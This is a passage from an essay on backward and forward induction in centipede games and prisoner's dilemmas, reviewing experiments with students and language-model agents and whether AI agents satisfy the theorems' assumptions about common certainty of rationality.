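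The main game had the same structure as Reny's game. The computer could take a payoff of 3 at move 1, or 2 at move 3. It could get 4 only if it passed twice and the student then made a mistake at move 4. As in Reny's game, a student who saw the computer pass at move 1 and reasoned by forward induction would pass at move 2.

In a second game, Ghosh and colleagues swapped two of the computer's payoffs, so that it received 2 for stopping at move 1 and 3 for stopping at move 3. Passing once and then stopping was now a sensible plan for the computer, so a student reasoning by forward induction would stop at move 2. Overall, students passed more often in the first game than in the second, as forward induction predicts.

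But a third game cast doubt on this explanation. It removed the computer's opening move from the first game, so the student moved first and had no earlier choice to interpret. Under forward induction, the student should now stop immediately. If students had been responding to the opening pass, they should have passed less often without it. Only six of the 50 did, while 24 passed more often.

The students may have been comparing the computer's possible future payoffs instead. One explained that the computer would choose the option with the higher average. Continuing could bring it 4 marbles or 1, an average of 2.5, which is better than a certain 2. By the same reasoning, it would take a certain 3 rather than gamble. This predicts more passing in the first game than in the second, without referring to the computer's opening move.

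Averaging 4 and 1 treats the student's last move as a coin toss, although one option was clearly better for her. A student who reasoned this way expected the computer to ignore her incentives at the last move, which suggests that she reasoned to a limited depth or thought the computer did. In another pair of games, the student's two final payoffs were equal, so treating the last move as a coin toss was reasonable. There too, removing the opening move did not have the effect that forward induction predicts. Twelve students passed more often with the opening move, and 17 more often without it.

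Ghosh and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of forward induction. They paid students a fixed 10 euros plus 4 cents for each marble won, so students had little to gain from working out what the computer was aiming for. One student described something close to forward induction. After noticing that the computer sometimes did not expect its opponent to maximise, this student took more risks and reported winning "a lot more".

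## How language-model agents play when the last move is known

In these games, a researcher gives a language model a written description of the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, asks for its next move, and repeats this until the game ends. The newest models in the studies below are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which predate the Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 generations.

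### Cooperation in round ten

The largest of these experiments, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games are about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and these ten produced 7,668 ten-round sequences. The prompt states that there will be ten rounds and gives the number of the current one, so it contains enough information to infer that nobody can reward or punish a move in round ten.

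These are the percentages of games in which five of the models cooperated:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

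Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperates in the last round of most games. Gemini 3 Pro often cooperates through round nine but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperates at all.

Claude Opus 4.6's 57 percent cooperation rate in round ten depends on its opponents. The nine most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed scripts such as tit-for-tat, "always cooperate" and "always defect", and played each script once per game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after a script cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after one defected. Its cooperation probably fell after round one because some scripts defected. If about 59 percent of the scripts cooperated in round nine, the same two response rates would give 57 percent in round ten, so the model seems to have treated the last round like any other.

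Defecting in the last round earns more points whatever the other player does, so choosing it requires no reasoning about him. A model that cooperates there is either pursuing something besides its own points or failing to make a simple comparison. Affonso leans towards the first explanation, since the Claude models' written reasons include fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, but accepts that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction. The sample prompt lists the points but has no instruction to maximise them. Affonso planned versions with stated goals but did not run them at scale.

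The prediction for round ten also differs among the ten games. In one, players harvest from a shared stock and get nothing if they take more than 70 units in total. If two players each take 35, neither can gain by taking more, so restraint is in each player's own interest. The percentages pool all ten games, so they don't show how much of the cooperation in round ten came from games like this.

GPT-5 Nano defected constantly, as backward induction prescribes, but a much simpler rule would produce the same play, which is to choose the move with the higher payoff within a single round. This rule does badly against tit-for-tat, and nothing in the prompt gave GPT-5 Nano a reason to expect an opponent who had also reasoned back from the end.

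### Reputation or a simpler rule

Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a selfish player imitates tit-for-tat to keep the other player cooperating. The Gemini 3 models' written explanations seem to support this comparison. References to trust and reputation are common through round nine, but words such as "defect" replace them in round ten.

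But reputation cannot explain cooperation in round nine, because only round ten is left and a selfish partner will defect in it regardless of the other player's reputation. Cooperating in round nine benefits a player only if the partner might copy it in round ten.

Suppose the partner is either a tit-for-tat player who has cooperated so far or a selfish player who will defect in rounds nine and ten. With the standard payoffs, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 against the tit-for-tat player and 0 + 1 = 1 against the selfish one. Defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6 against the tit-for-tat player and 1 + 1 = 2 against the selfish one. So cooperating in round nine has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a tit-for-tat partner is above one third.

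In the model of Kreps and colleagues, Bob reasons this way because he is unsure about Ann. A selfish Ann who is building a reputation would already defect in round nine. So Gemini 3 Pro's play is a good reply to someone who may be a tit-for-tat player, but a bad one to someone who is certain to be rational.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model follows two rules that require no beliefs about its partner: return cooperation for cooperation, and defect when the prompt says the round is the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 78 percent of the time after a script had cooperated (a figure that includes round ten) and 3 percent of the time after the script had defected. GPT-4.1, an older model from another developer, showed a similar drop in cooperation at the end. Both rules are common in writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model could have learned them without reasoning them out.

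Two changes to the prompt would help separate these explanations. If the prompt said that the partner could not see earlier moves, a player who cooperates for the sake of reputation should defect at once, while a player following the two rules would play as before. If it said that the partner would certainly defect in round ten, a player who reasons backward should defect in round nine, while a player following the two rules would again play as before.

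### Choices at every move of a centipede game

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, had eight models play two versions of a six-move centipede game. The pile starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass, and whoever stops takes three quarters of it. If nobody stops, each player gets nothing in one version and 140 points in the other. Under backward induction, the first player stops immediately in both versions.

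| Move | Player 1 gets if play stops here | Player 2 gets | Chance of a pass next that would justify passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1) | 30 | 10 | above 14% |
| 2 (player 2) | 20 | 60 | above 33% |
| 3 (player 1) | 90 | 30 | above 45% |
| 4 (player 2) | 40 | 120 | above 54% |
| 5 (player 1) | 150 | 50 | no chance is high enough |
| 6 (player 2) | 60 | 180 | no later move |

The last column applies to a player who cares only about her own points and plans to stop at her next turn. Early in the game, passing can be justified even if she thinks the other player is only modestly likely to pass. At move 5, no belief can justify passing, because the first player would give up a certain 150 points for at most 140.

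Saponara and colleagues described each position in a separate prompt, instead of having the models play each other, and recorded the probability of each answer. This let them also record choices at off-path positions, which a model would not reach in actual play. For example, a model that stops at move 1 never reaches move 3, but they could still ask for its choice there by stating in the prompt that it had passed at move 1 and the other player had passed at move 2.

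The method comes close to Stalnaker's reading of "if play reached this position", since the model sees the earlier passes before it answers. However, the prompt attributes to the model a pass that it might never have made, and because each answer responds to a separate prompt, the six answers need not belong to a single plan.

The models' choices varied widely:

- **Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4-Nano** stopped almost with certainty at most moves.
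- **GPT-5.4** stopped almost with certainty from move 3 onwards.
- **GPT-5.4-Mini and Llama-3.3-70B** were less likely to stop at move 4 than at the moves around it. The same happened at move 6 in the version with an equal split.
- **GPT-5.1** always passed in the version with an equal split. In the other version, its probability of stopping rose sharply only in the second half.

A model can stop often without using backward induction. Saponara and colleagues also ran a comprehension test, and most of the models answered all its questions correctly more than 97 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B did so less than 23 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-Mini and GPT-5.4-Nano nearly always failed a question about what the second player gets if he passes at move 2 and the first player then stops. The answer is 30, which the second player has to compare with 60 when he decides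 at move 2. A model that cannot find this number cannot reason back through that move, so something other than backward induction must have led GPT-5.4-Nano to stop.

GPT-5.1's passes at moves 5 and 6 are equally hard to reconcile with the stated payoffs. At move 6, it gave up 180 points for 140. No move followed, so doubt about the other player cannot explain this choice. Either the model gave weight to the other player's points or to an equal split, or it did not compare the numbers.

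The same experiment shows that models can act on concern for the other player when a prompt describes it. Saponara and colleagues gave the models records of how real people had divided points with a stranger and told them to act accordingly. Models given the records of more generous people stopped less often at every move, except the last move in the version where passing leaves both players with nothing. But the researchers found no link between the preferences the models expressed without these records and how they played the centipede game by default.

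All eight models answered with their reasoning mode switched off, and Saponara and colleagues took the probabilities from the first token (word or word fragment) of each answer. The models therefore could not write out the steps from move 6 back to move 1 before choosing, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would choose after working through the game.

### Models that reason before they answer

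Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, included three models that reason before answering: o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models and three others played prisoner's dilemmas against one another. In some games the prompt stated a length of one, two or four rounds. In others it gave the probability that another round would follow. These are the percentages of cooperative choices:

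| Model | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 65.9 |

o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected about as often in games with no known last round as in games of stated length, where they seemed to reason backward almost perfectly. In the games with no known last round, each player gets 65 per round if both cooperate and 35 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 100. Each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Against a grim-trigger partner, steady cooperation yields an average of 4 × 65 = 260, and defecting from the start yields 100 + 3 × 35 = 205. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, though constant defection is one too. The two models may simply have defected because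 it yields more in any single round.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 62.5 percent of the time when the prompt gave a continuation probability of zero and 25 percent of the time when it specified one round, even though both prompts describe a one-round game. Zheng and colleagues average their figures over all rounds, so the figures don't show whether any model began to defect near the end.

Affonso compared three models with counterparts that think before answering. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 percent of the time without thinking and 39 percent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29 percent of the time without thinking and 27 percent with it. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, cooperated 31 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, which does, cooperated 37 percent of the time. The thinking version scored higher for strategic depth in all three pairs, but those scores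 combine centipede games with number-guessing games.

DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 37 percent of the time in one experiment and less than 2 percent of the time in the other. The experiments used different games, opponents and prompts, so it is hard to say why the rates differed. A cooperation rate from one experiment is evidently a poor predictor of how the same model will play in another.

### A horizon that players know and one that only the researcher knows

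Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether Qwen 2.5 models, an older family, respond to the length of a game. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player. The group gains 0.6 per token contributed, but the contributor loses 0.6, so a selfish player should give nothing in the last round and, by backward induction, in any earlier round.

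Only the instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed more when another round was always possible than when the prompt gave a fixed length, by between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens. The smaller models contributed about the same in both cases. When the prompt announced the last round, the largest model still contributed its usual amount, except at one randomness setting, which Teo treats as noise.

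Teo concludes that the model retrieves a general association between open-ended games and cooperation and does not reason from its position in the game. The second claim is well supported for the models he tested, because a model that keeps contributing in a round it knows to be the last has not taken even the first step of backward induction. The claim about retrieval is more speculative, because Teo observed the model's choices, not its internal workings. He thinks larger models may be able to reason backward, since some of those Affonso tested defect in round ten. But defecting in round ten is only the first step. The next would be to defect in round nine because the other player will defect in round ten.

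In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds. The prompt showed the number of the current round but not the total, so the models could not reason backward from the last round. The first release of the study, in March 2026, described a game with a known upper limit and judged the models against the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later withdrew that comparison.

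They were right to do so, because backward induction has to start from a round that the players know to be the last. These models had no information that round 15 was the last. With the standard payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner has a higher expected payoff than defecting as long as the chance of another round stays above one half. The models cooperated in about 90 percent of rounds 11 to 15. That may have been reasonable given the information they had, so it doesn't show whether they can reason backward.

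The correction also dealt with a recording error that could spoil a test even with a known horizon. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Some reasoning models reached the limit before answering, and the software recorded the empty reply as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of 1,920 rounds played by Kimi K2 Thinking. Recorded cooperation across all models fell to 76 percent, although it stayed near 90 percent among the actual answers. A decline like this is easily mistaken for players starting to defect as the end approaches. Because long reasoning causes the error, it can also make the models that reason most appear to follow backward induction most closely.

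In a different game from the same study, rewording the rules raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 percent to between 65 and 67 percent, but left Claude Haiku 4.5's at about 59 percent. A result from a single wording may therefore reflect the wording as much as the model.

### What a test of mutual certainty would need

Aumann's and Ben-Porath's theorems concern players who are certain of each other's rationality, and none of these experiments shows that the models were. Affonso's prompt mentions only "another player". Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro faced scripts, some of which cooperate in round ten, so the models would often have been wrong to be certain that their partners were rational. Saponara and colleagues described a game of complete information, which means that the players know the payoffs, but not necessarily how the other player reasons. Zheng and colleagues told each model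 that it was an undergraduate in a research project, which gave it little reason to expect perfectly rational partners.

These experiments also did not measure what the models believed about each other's rationality. Teo came closest when he told a model the average contribution of the others and recorded its response. This shows how the model reacts to information about other players, but not what it expects of them without that information.

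A better test could use the four-move centipede game, where only three layers of certainty are needed. It would have five parts:

1. **Check the payoffs.** Each model answers comprehension questions and chooses as Bob at move 4. A model that passes there is not maximising its stated points, so the theorems do not apply to it with those payoffs.
2. **Give the players common information.** Both receive the same evidence that the other chooses the better payoff, such as a record of its choices at move 4. Both also learn that the other has received the same evidence.
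3. **Measure beliefs before play.** Ann and Bob each state how likely the other is to stop at each later move, and what they think the other expects of them. This is necessary because a model may not believe a statement just because the prompt contains it.
4. **Measure beliefs after a pass.** Bob states again how likely Ann is to stop at move 3. In some games he knows that a random device sometimes changes a move, and in others that every move is the player's own choice. If Ann never passes by choice, the researcher can ask Bob what he would believe if she did.
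5. **Vary the doubt directly.** In separate games, Bob faces a program that will pass at move 3 with a stated probability. If he acts on his beliefs, he should start to pass at move 2 when this probability rises above one third.

Each part needs several wordings and enough room for the model to finish its reasoning. The software should record a missing answer as missing.

Bob's answers after a pass would bear most directly on the dispute. Suppose he began almost certain that Ann was rational. If he knows that she passed by choice and still expects her to stop at move 3, he is revising his beliefs as backward induction requires. If he instead gives her more than a one-third chance of passing again, his view of her has changed as Ben-Porath's model allows. If he expects another pass only when he knows that the first was deliberate, and not when a random device may have caused it, then what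 he does depends on how he explains the first pass.

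## Whether AI agents meet the assumptions of the theorems

The theorems that imply Ann stops at move 1 assume more than competence. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, this certainty must be common, and it must persist after a surprising move. The theorems also assume that Bob's strategy stays fixed when Ann considers a different move, so her choice must not be evidence about his. AI agents could meet some of these conditions better than people do, and others much worse.

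### Certainty that the other agent is rational

A developer can test an AI agent far more thoroughly than anyone can test a person. If a model plays Bob's position at move 4 a thousand times and stops every time, its true rate of passing there is very probably below 0.3 percent. Ann should stop at move 3 as long as that rate is below one third, so the evidence is more than enough for this step.

But the test covers only agents that run under the same conditions. A deployed agent also has instructions from its operator, which Ann may not see and which can change its goals. Knowledge in Aumann's sense would require something stronger, such as a proof about Bob's program, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large language model.

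Move 4 is also the easiest position, because Bob needs no belief about Ann there. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in positions where a good choice depends on what the opponent is like. Just before each choice, it used a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity to estimate what the model had worked out about the opponent. Acting optimally on those estimates would have earned the models more in about 95 percent of games. Anyone certain that these models always choose their best reply would be wrong. However, in the repeated games the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first.

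People seem ready to credit language models with rationality. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes had people play a number-guessing game in which players who keep reasoning about each other's choices end up choosing zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. They attributed this to the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, to their willingness to cooperate. In a centipede game, expecting Bob to be rational would be a reason to stop, while expecting him to cooperate would be a reason to pass.

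### Making the certainty common

The four-move game needs only three layers of certainty, and a shared prompt seems a natural way to create them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same information and told each that the other was seeing it too. If Ann and Bob run on the same model, each can also work out what the other expects by asking what it would expect in the other's place.

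Both methods fail if one agent has private instructions. They can fail even if neither does, because Ann may be unable to rule out that Bob's operator added a line to his prompt, or that Bob suspects her operator added one to hers. In the reputation models, this kind of doubt was enough to sustain long cooperation in a long game. Common certainty therefore seems most plausible when a single operator controls both agents and shows each the other's full instructions, and least plausible when the agents work for operators who don't know each other.

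### Whether random errors are independent slips

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model that stops with probability 0.99 will therefore occasionally pass. These accidental passes resemble Selten's trembles. Ben-Porath showed that rare mistakes restore backward induction if one mistake doesn't make another much more likely.

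Ann's choices may depend on each other even though the draws are independent. By move 3, her prompt shows that she passed at move 1, and a model that tends to continue the pattern in its prompt may pass again. Bob needs to know how likely a second pass is given that record. In Saponara and colleagues' six-move game, GPT-5.4 stopped at move 3 even when told that it had passed at move 1, as the slip explanation requires, but GPT-5.1 often passed again.

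Chance can also enter earlier, while a model is predicting what the opponent will do. Kang (2026) argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that a language model draws one hypothesis about the opponent at random, with likelier hypotheses drawn more often, and then chooses the best reply to it instead of maximising expected payoff.

Suppose that in the four-move game Ann thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Bob stops at move 2, a 6 percent chance that he passes and then stops at move 4, and a 4 percent chance that he always passes. If she maximised her expected payoff, she would take the 2 at move 1, because no plan that starts with a pass is worth more than 1.32. If she instead draws one hypothesis according to these probabilities and acts on it, she passes in 10 percent of games, and in 40 percent of those she plans to pass again.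 Bob should then pass as well, because that chance is above his threshold of one third, even though her first pass was random. Drawing again at move 3 would not change this, because once Bob has passed, Ann thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he always passes.

Training can make errors persistent too. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models consistently favoured actions labelled with certain letters. If Ann passed because "pass" was labelled with the letter she favours, she will probably favour it again at move 3. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different developers make similar errors, so Bob may have the same bias and fail to recognise hers.

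An agent with hidden instructions to pass throughout is a committed type. Like the muddled Anns, a few such agents can undermine the explanation that an unexpected pass was a slip. If the other agents plan to stop but slip once in 100 moves, Bob should stop only if instructed agents are rarer than about one in 200. If the others slip only once in 1,000 moves, the limit falls to about one in 2,000. Deviations by more reliable agents are therefore more informative, because they are less likely to be accidents.

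When both agents run on the same model, Bob can do something people cannot, which is to put a copy of himself in Ann's position many times and see how often it passes at move 1 and at move 3. But if the copies hardly ever pass at move 1 but Ann did, she probably has an instruction that Bob can't see, and the copies are then a poor guide to what she will do at move 3.

### From moves to beliefs, and from beliefs to moves

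Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested separately whether a model can work out an opponent's beliefs and whether it can use them. The game was repeated hide-and-seek. In each round both players choose one of two actions. If the actions match, the seeker wins a point and the hider loses one, and if they differ, the scores are reversed. The opponents were programs, several of which kept explicit beliefs about the model's next action, so Xie and colleagues knew the right answer at every point.

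When GPT-5.4 was given the rules by which an opponent updated its beliefs, it computed the opponent's action probabilities to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from past moves, and its average squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 that a constant guess of 50 percent would have produced. When Xie and colleagues supplied the correct beliefs, the share of GPT-5.4's choices that matched the best reply rose from 66.7 to 96.3 percent. That comparison is based on only six matches, but the difference is large.

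For GPT-5.4, then, the inference was the weak step. The smaller models that Sobotka and colleagues studied also had trouble with the next step, acting on their beliefs. The decoded beliefs influenced these models' actions more when they were put into the prompt than when they were left implicit, but the models did not consistently earn more as a result. In four of five tests, the beliefs decoded from a model's internal activity were also more accurate than the ones it stated when asked. So if a researcher asks Bob what he believes after Ann's pass, his answer may differ from the information behind his move.

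Neither result shows how a model revises a belief it was certain of. In hide-and-seek, the opponent may choose either action in any round, so no move is as surprising as Ann passing when she was certain to stop.

### Learning over many rounds

Agents with poor initial beliefs might still learn to play an equilibrium. Kang proves that they do under two main conditions:

- Each agent updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule, and its initial beliefs rule out nothing that can actually happen.
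- Each agent's plan eventually becomes, and stays, nearly the best reply to its beliefs.

Play is then close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game from some round onwards. An agent that draws one hypothesis at a time can meet the second condition if it considers a finite list of opponent strategies that includes the true one. It must also eventually learn which of them is right, apart from differences that don't affect its payoffs.

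Kang's theorem applies to games that repeat forever, with later payoffs counting for less, so it doesn't cover a game with a known last round. It sets no limit on how long the learning takes, so a ten-round game could end before the agents have learned. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players can sustain constant cooperation or constant defection, but when the last round is known, they defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium.

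Kang also considers agents that predict only the opponent's next move and respond to that prediction. Under similar conditions, they learn to play an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting, even if the repeated game never ends.

Initial beliefs must give some probability to everything that can happen. This resembles a condition in Ben-Porath's second theorem, which requires each player to give some probability to the other's actual type. Both conditions prevent surprises that would leave a player free to believe anything.

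Language models probably do not meet Kang's conditions unaided. He cites research in which models learn from a prompt roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but Sobotka and colleagues found that the models they tested drifted away from Bayes' rule over long interactions. In Kang's own experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B, the model picked a description of the opponent from a fixed list, but much of the rationality came from a procedure that then simulated several replies and selected the best.

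### Choices that are evidence about each other

In *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined humanity playing exactly 100 rounds against an AI that cares only about paperclips. Backward induction implies that both should defect in every round. Yudkowsky asked whether readers really thought this was rational for both sides.

One argument against defecting applies when the players reason alike. Two identical programs that receive the same information and use no randomness will always make the same move. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, they therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and both get a higher payoff from cooperating. The case for defecting then seems to fail in round ten, before backward reasoning can extend it to earlier rounds.

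Whether it really fails depends on how a rational agent should treat the link between Ann's choice and her copy's. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the option that would be the best news about what will happen. If Ann cooperates, her copy has probably cooperated too, so she should cooperate. According to causal decision theory, only the effects of her choice count. Her cooperation doesn't cause her copy's, so she should defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that philosophers have disagreed about this since 1969. AI agents are more likely than people to face near-perfect copies of themselves, because software is copied all the time.

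Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models respond to such a link. In their one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They collected ten answers at each level.

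When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. As the stated similarity rose, the models differed:

- **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B** always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.
- **GPT-5.4 mini** defected at every level. Its written reasoning tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence.
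- **Claude Haiku 4.5** cooperated in 70 percent of cases at a similarity of 80 percent, but never at higher levels.
- **GPT-4o** mixed cooperation and defection at every level.

The cooperation doesn't seem to come from generosity. Individual payoff was an important consideration in the models' written reasoning at every level, and concern for joint welfare was mostly absent. A simple calculation also predicts much of the pattern. Suppose both agents would defect, and one considers cooperating instead. If there is a probability *b* that the other would switch too, and otherwise the other would still defect, she expects 2*b* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she should cooperate when *b* is above one half. At high reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at about that point. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5, the threshold fell to 20 percent,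 and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate at lower scores.

But the models were bad at telling whether a similarity score was meaningful. Some prompts attributed the score to a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, which is no evidence of how an agent makes decisions. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. When the prompt described the same scores as differences instead of similarities, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero.

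When Kundu and colleagues calculated the score from real answers, the models' results depended heavily on the type of question. The models averaged 1.73 points when the score was based on moral dilemmas, close to the 2 points for mutual cooperation. They averaged 1.02 when it was based on very difficult exam questions, on which their answers differed more.

All of these games had a single round, so the experiment didn't test backward induction. But it suggests that a model that defects in an ordinary final round might cooperate in that round if it believes its opponent reasons the same way. If both agents expected this, they would no longer be certain in earlier rounds that the game would end in defection.

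### Agents that read each other's code

An agent that can read its opponent's program doesn't have to rely on similarity. The obvious method is to run the other program and see what it does, but if both agents try this, each waits for the other forever. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid the loop by having the programs search for proofs. They consider three programs for the one-round game:

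- **CliqueBot** cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. Two versions that differ in a trivial detail defect against each other.
- **FairBot** cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.
- **PrudentBot** also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It therefore takes advantage of programs that always cooperate, whereas FairBot cooperates with them.

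None of the three cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its formal system proves only true statements. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do against each other, since each cooperates only if the other does. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement.

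If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's design. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program that needs no proofs. It cooperates with probability 1 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, they start a chain of nested simulations, which ends after about 100 steps on average and always in cooperation. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an owner who switched to a program that always defects would reduce their own expected payoff from 3 to 1.04.

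Code-reading would also allow cooperation in the four-move centipede game. Suppose Bob's designer submits a program that always passes, and Ann's designer submits one that passes twice if Bob's program is exactly that one and otherwise stops at move 1. Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5. Bob would get 6 by stopping at move 4, but any change to his program would make Ann stop at move 1 and leave him with 1.

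### Agents that expect others to notice or predict them

An agent's plans are often partly visible, for example because someone can read its reasoning or logs. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) study players who believe that if they changed their strategies, the others might notice and change theirs. In one example, two firms can sue each other. If suing gains a firm 1 and being sued costs it 100, a chance of just over 1 percent that its plan leaks and provokes a lawsuit in return is enough to deter it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance that a plan to defect leaks and provokes defection in return would have to be above one half.

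Halpern and Pass strengthen common belief in rationality by requiring each player to believe that the others are rational and would remain so even if she switched strategies, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. This condition rules out few strategies, because at each step it eliminates a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can bring 3 and defection can bring as little as 1, so cooperation survives. But if each player also believes that the other would not react to a switch, both defect, as in the usual analysis.

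Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, go further and assume that the players predict each other perfectly. A player then reasons that if she were going to choose differently, those who moved before her would have foreseen it and acted differently. Fourny and colleagues look for an outcome that the players could all foresee without anyone having a reason to prevent it. In the four-move game, this works as follows:

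1. Play can't end at move 2. If Ann foresaw that, she would take 2 at move 1 instead of getting 1.
2. Every other ending after a pass gives Ann at least 3, so she passes. Bob can't stop at move 2, so he passes too.
3. Play can't end at move 4 with Bob stopping. If Ann foresaw that, she would take 4 at move 3 instead of getting 3.
4. That leaves only passing throughout, which gives Ann 6 and Bob 5.

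The obvious objection is that Bob should stop at move 4, since Ann has already made both of her moves and stopping gets him 6. Fourny and colleagues accept that Bob can't change the past, but they think he should still pass because Ann would never have let him reach move 4 if she had foreseen him stopping there.

The argument is more persuasive as advice to Bob's designer, who chooses before Ann moves. Suppose play has reached move 3, and Ann tests a copy of Bob to forecast what he will do at move 4. If her forecast is right with probability *a*, a Bob built to pass gets 5*a* + 3(1 − *a*) on average, and a Bob built to stop gets 3*a* + 6(1 − *a*). His designer should therefore build him to pass if *a* is above 60 percent. Ann's forecasts can be imperfect as long as they depend on what Bob will really do.

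### A different game or a different kind of rationality

These results are consistent with the theorems about backward induction. Aumann's test of rationality compares a player's options given the strategies the other players actually have. When agents react to each other's programs, that comparison leaves out how the others would respond if she changed her program.

Conitzer and Oesterheld model the interaction between code-reading agents as a different game, in which the designers are the players and the programs are their strategies. They then analyse it in the ordinary way. Each designer holds the other's program fixed, and cooperation is a Nash equilibrium because the programs respond to each other. The same approach works when an agent's plan leaks before the other agent has to move, since the leak gives the other agent new information.

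This reply is less convincing for copies that cannot observe each other. They have the same moves, payoffs and information as any two players in the prisoner's dilemma, so calling it a different game doesn't settle whether they should cooperate. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation would defect however high the score. Fourny and colleagues keep the game and common knowledge of rationality but change what counts as rational. In these cases the disagreement is about what rationality means, and Aumann's proofs can't resolve it because they assume one side's answer.
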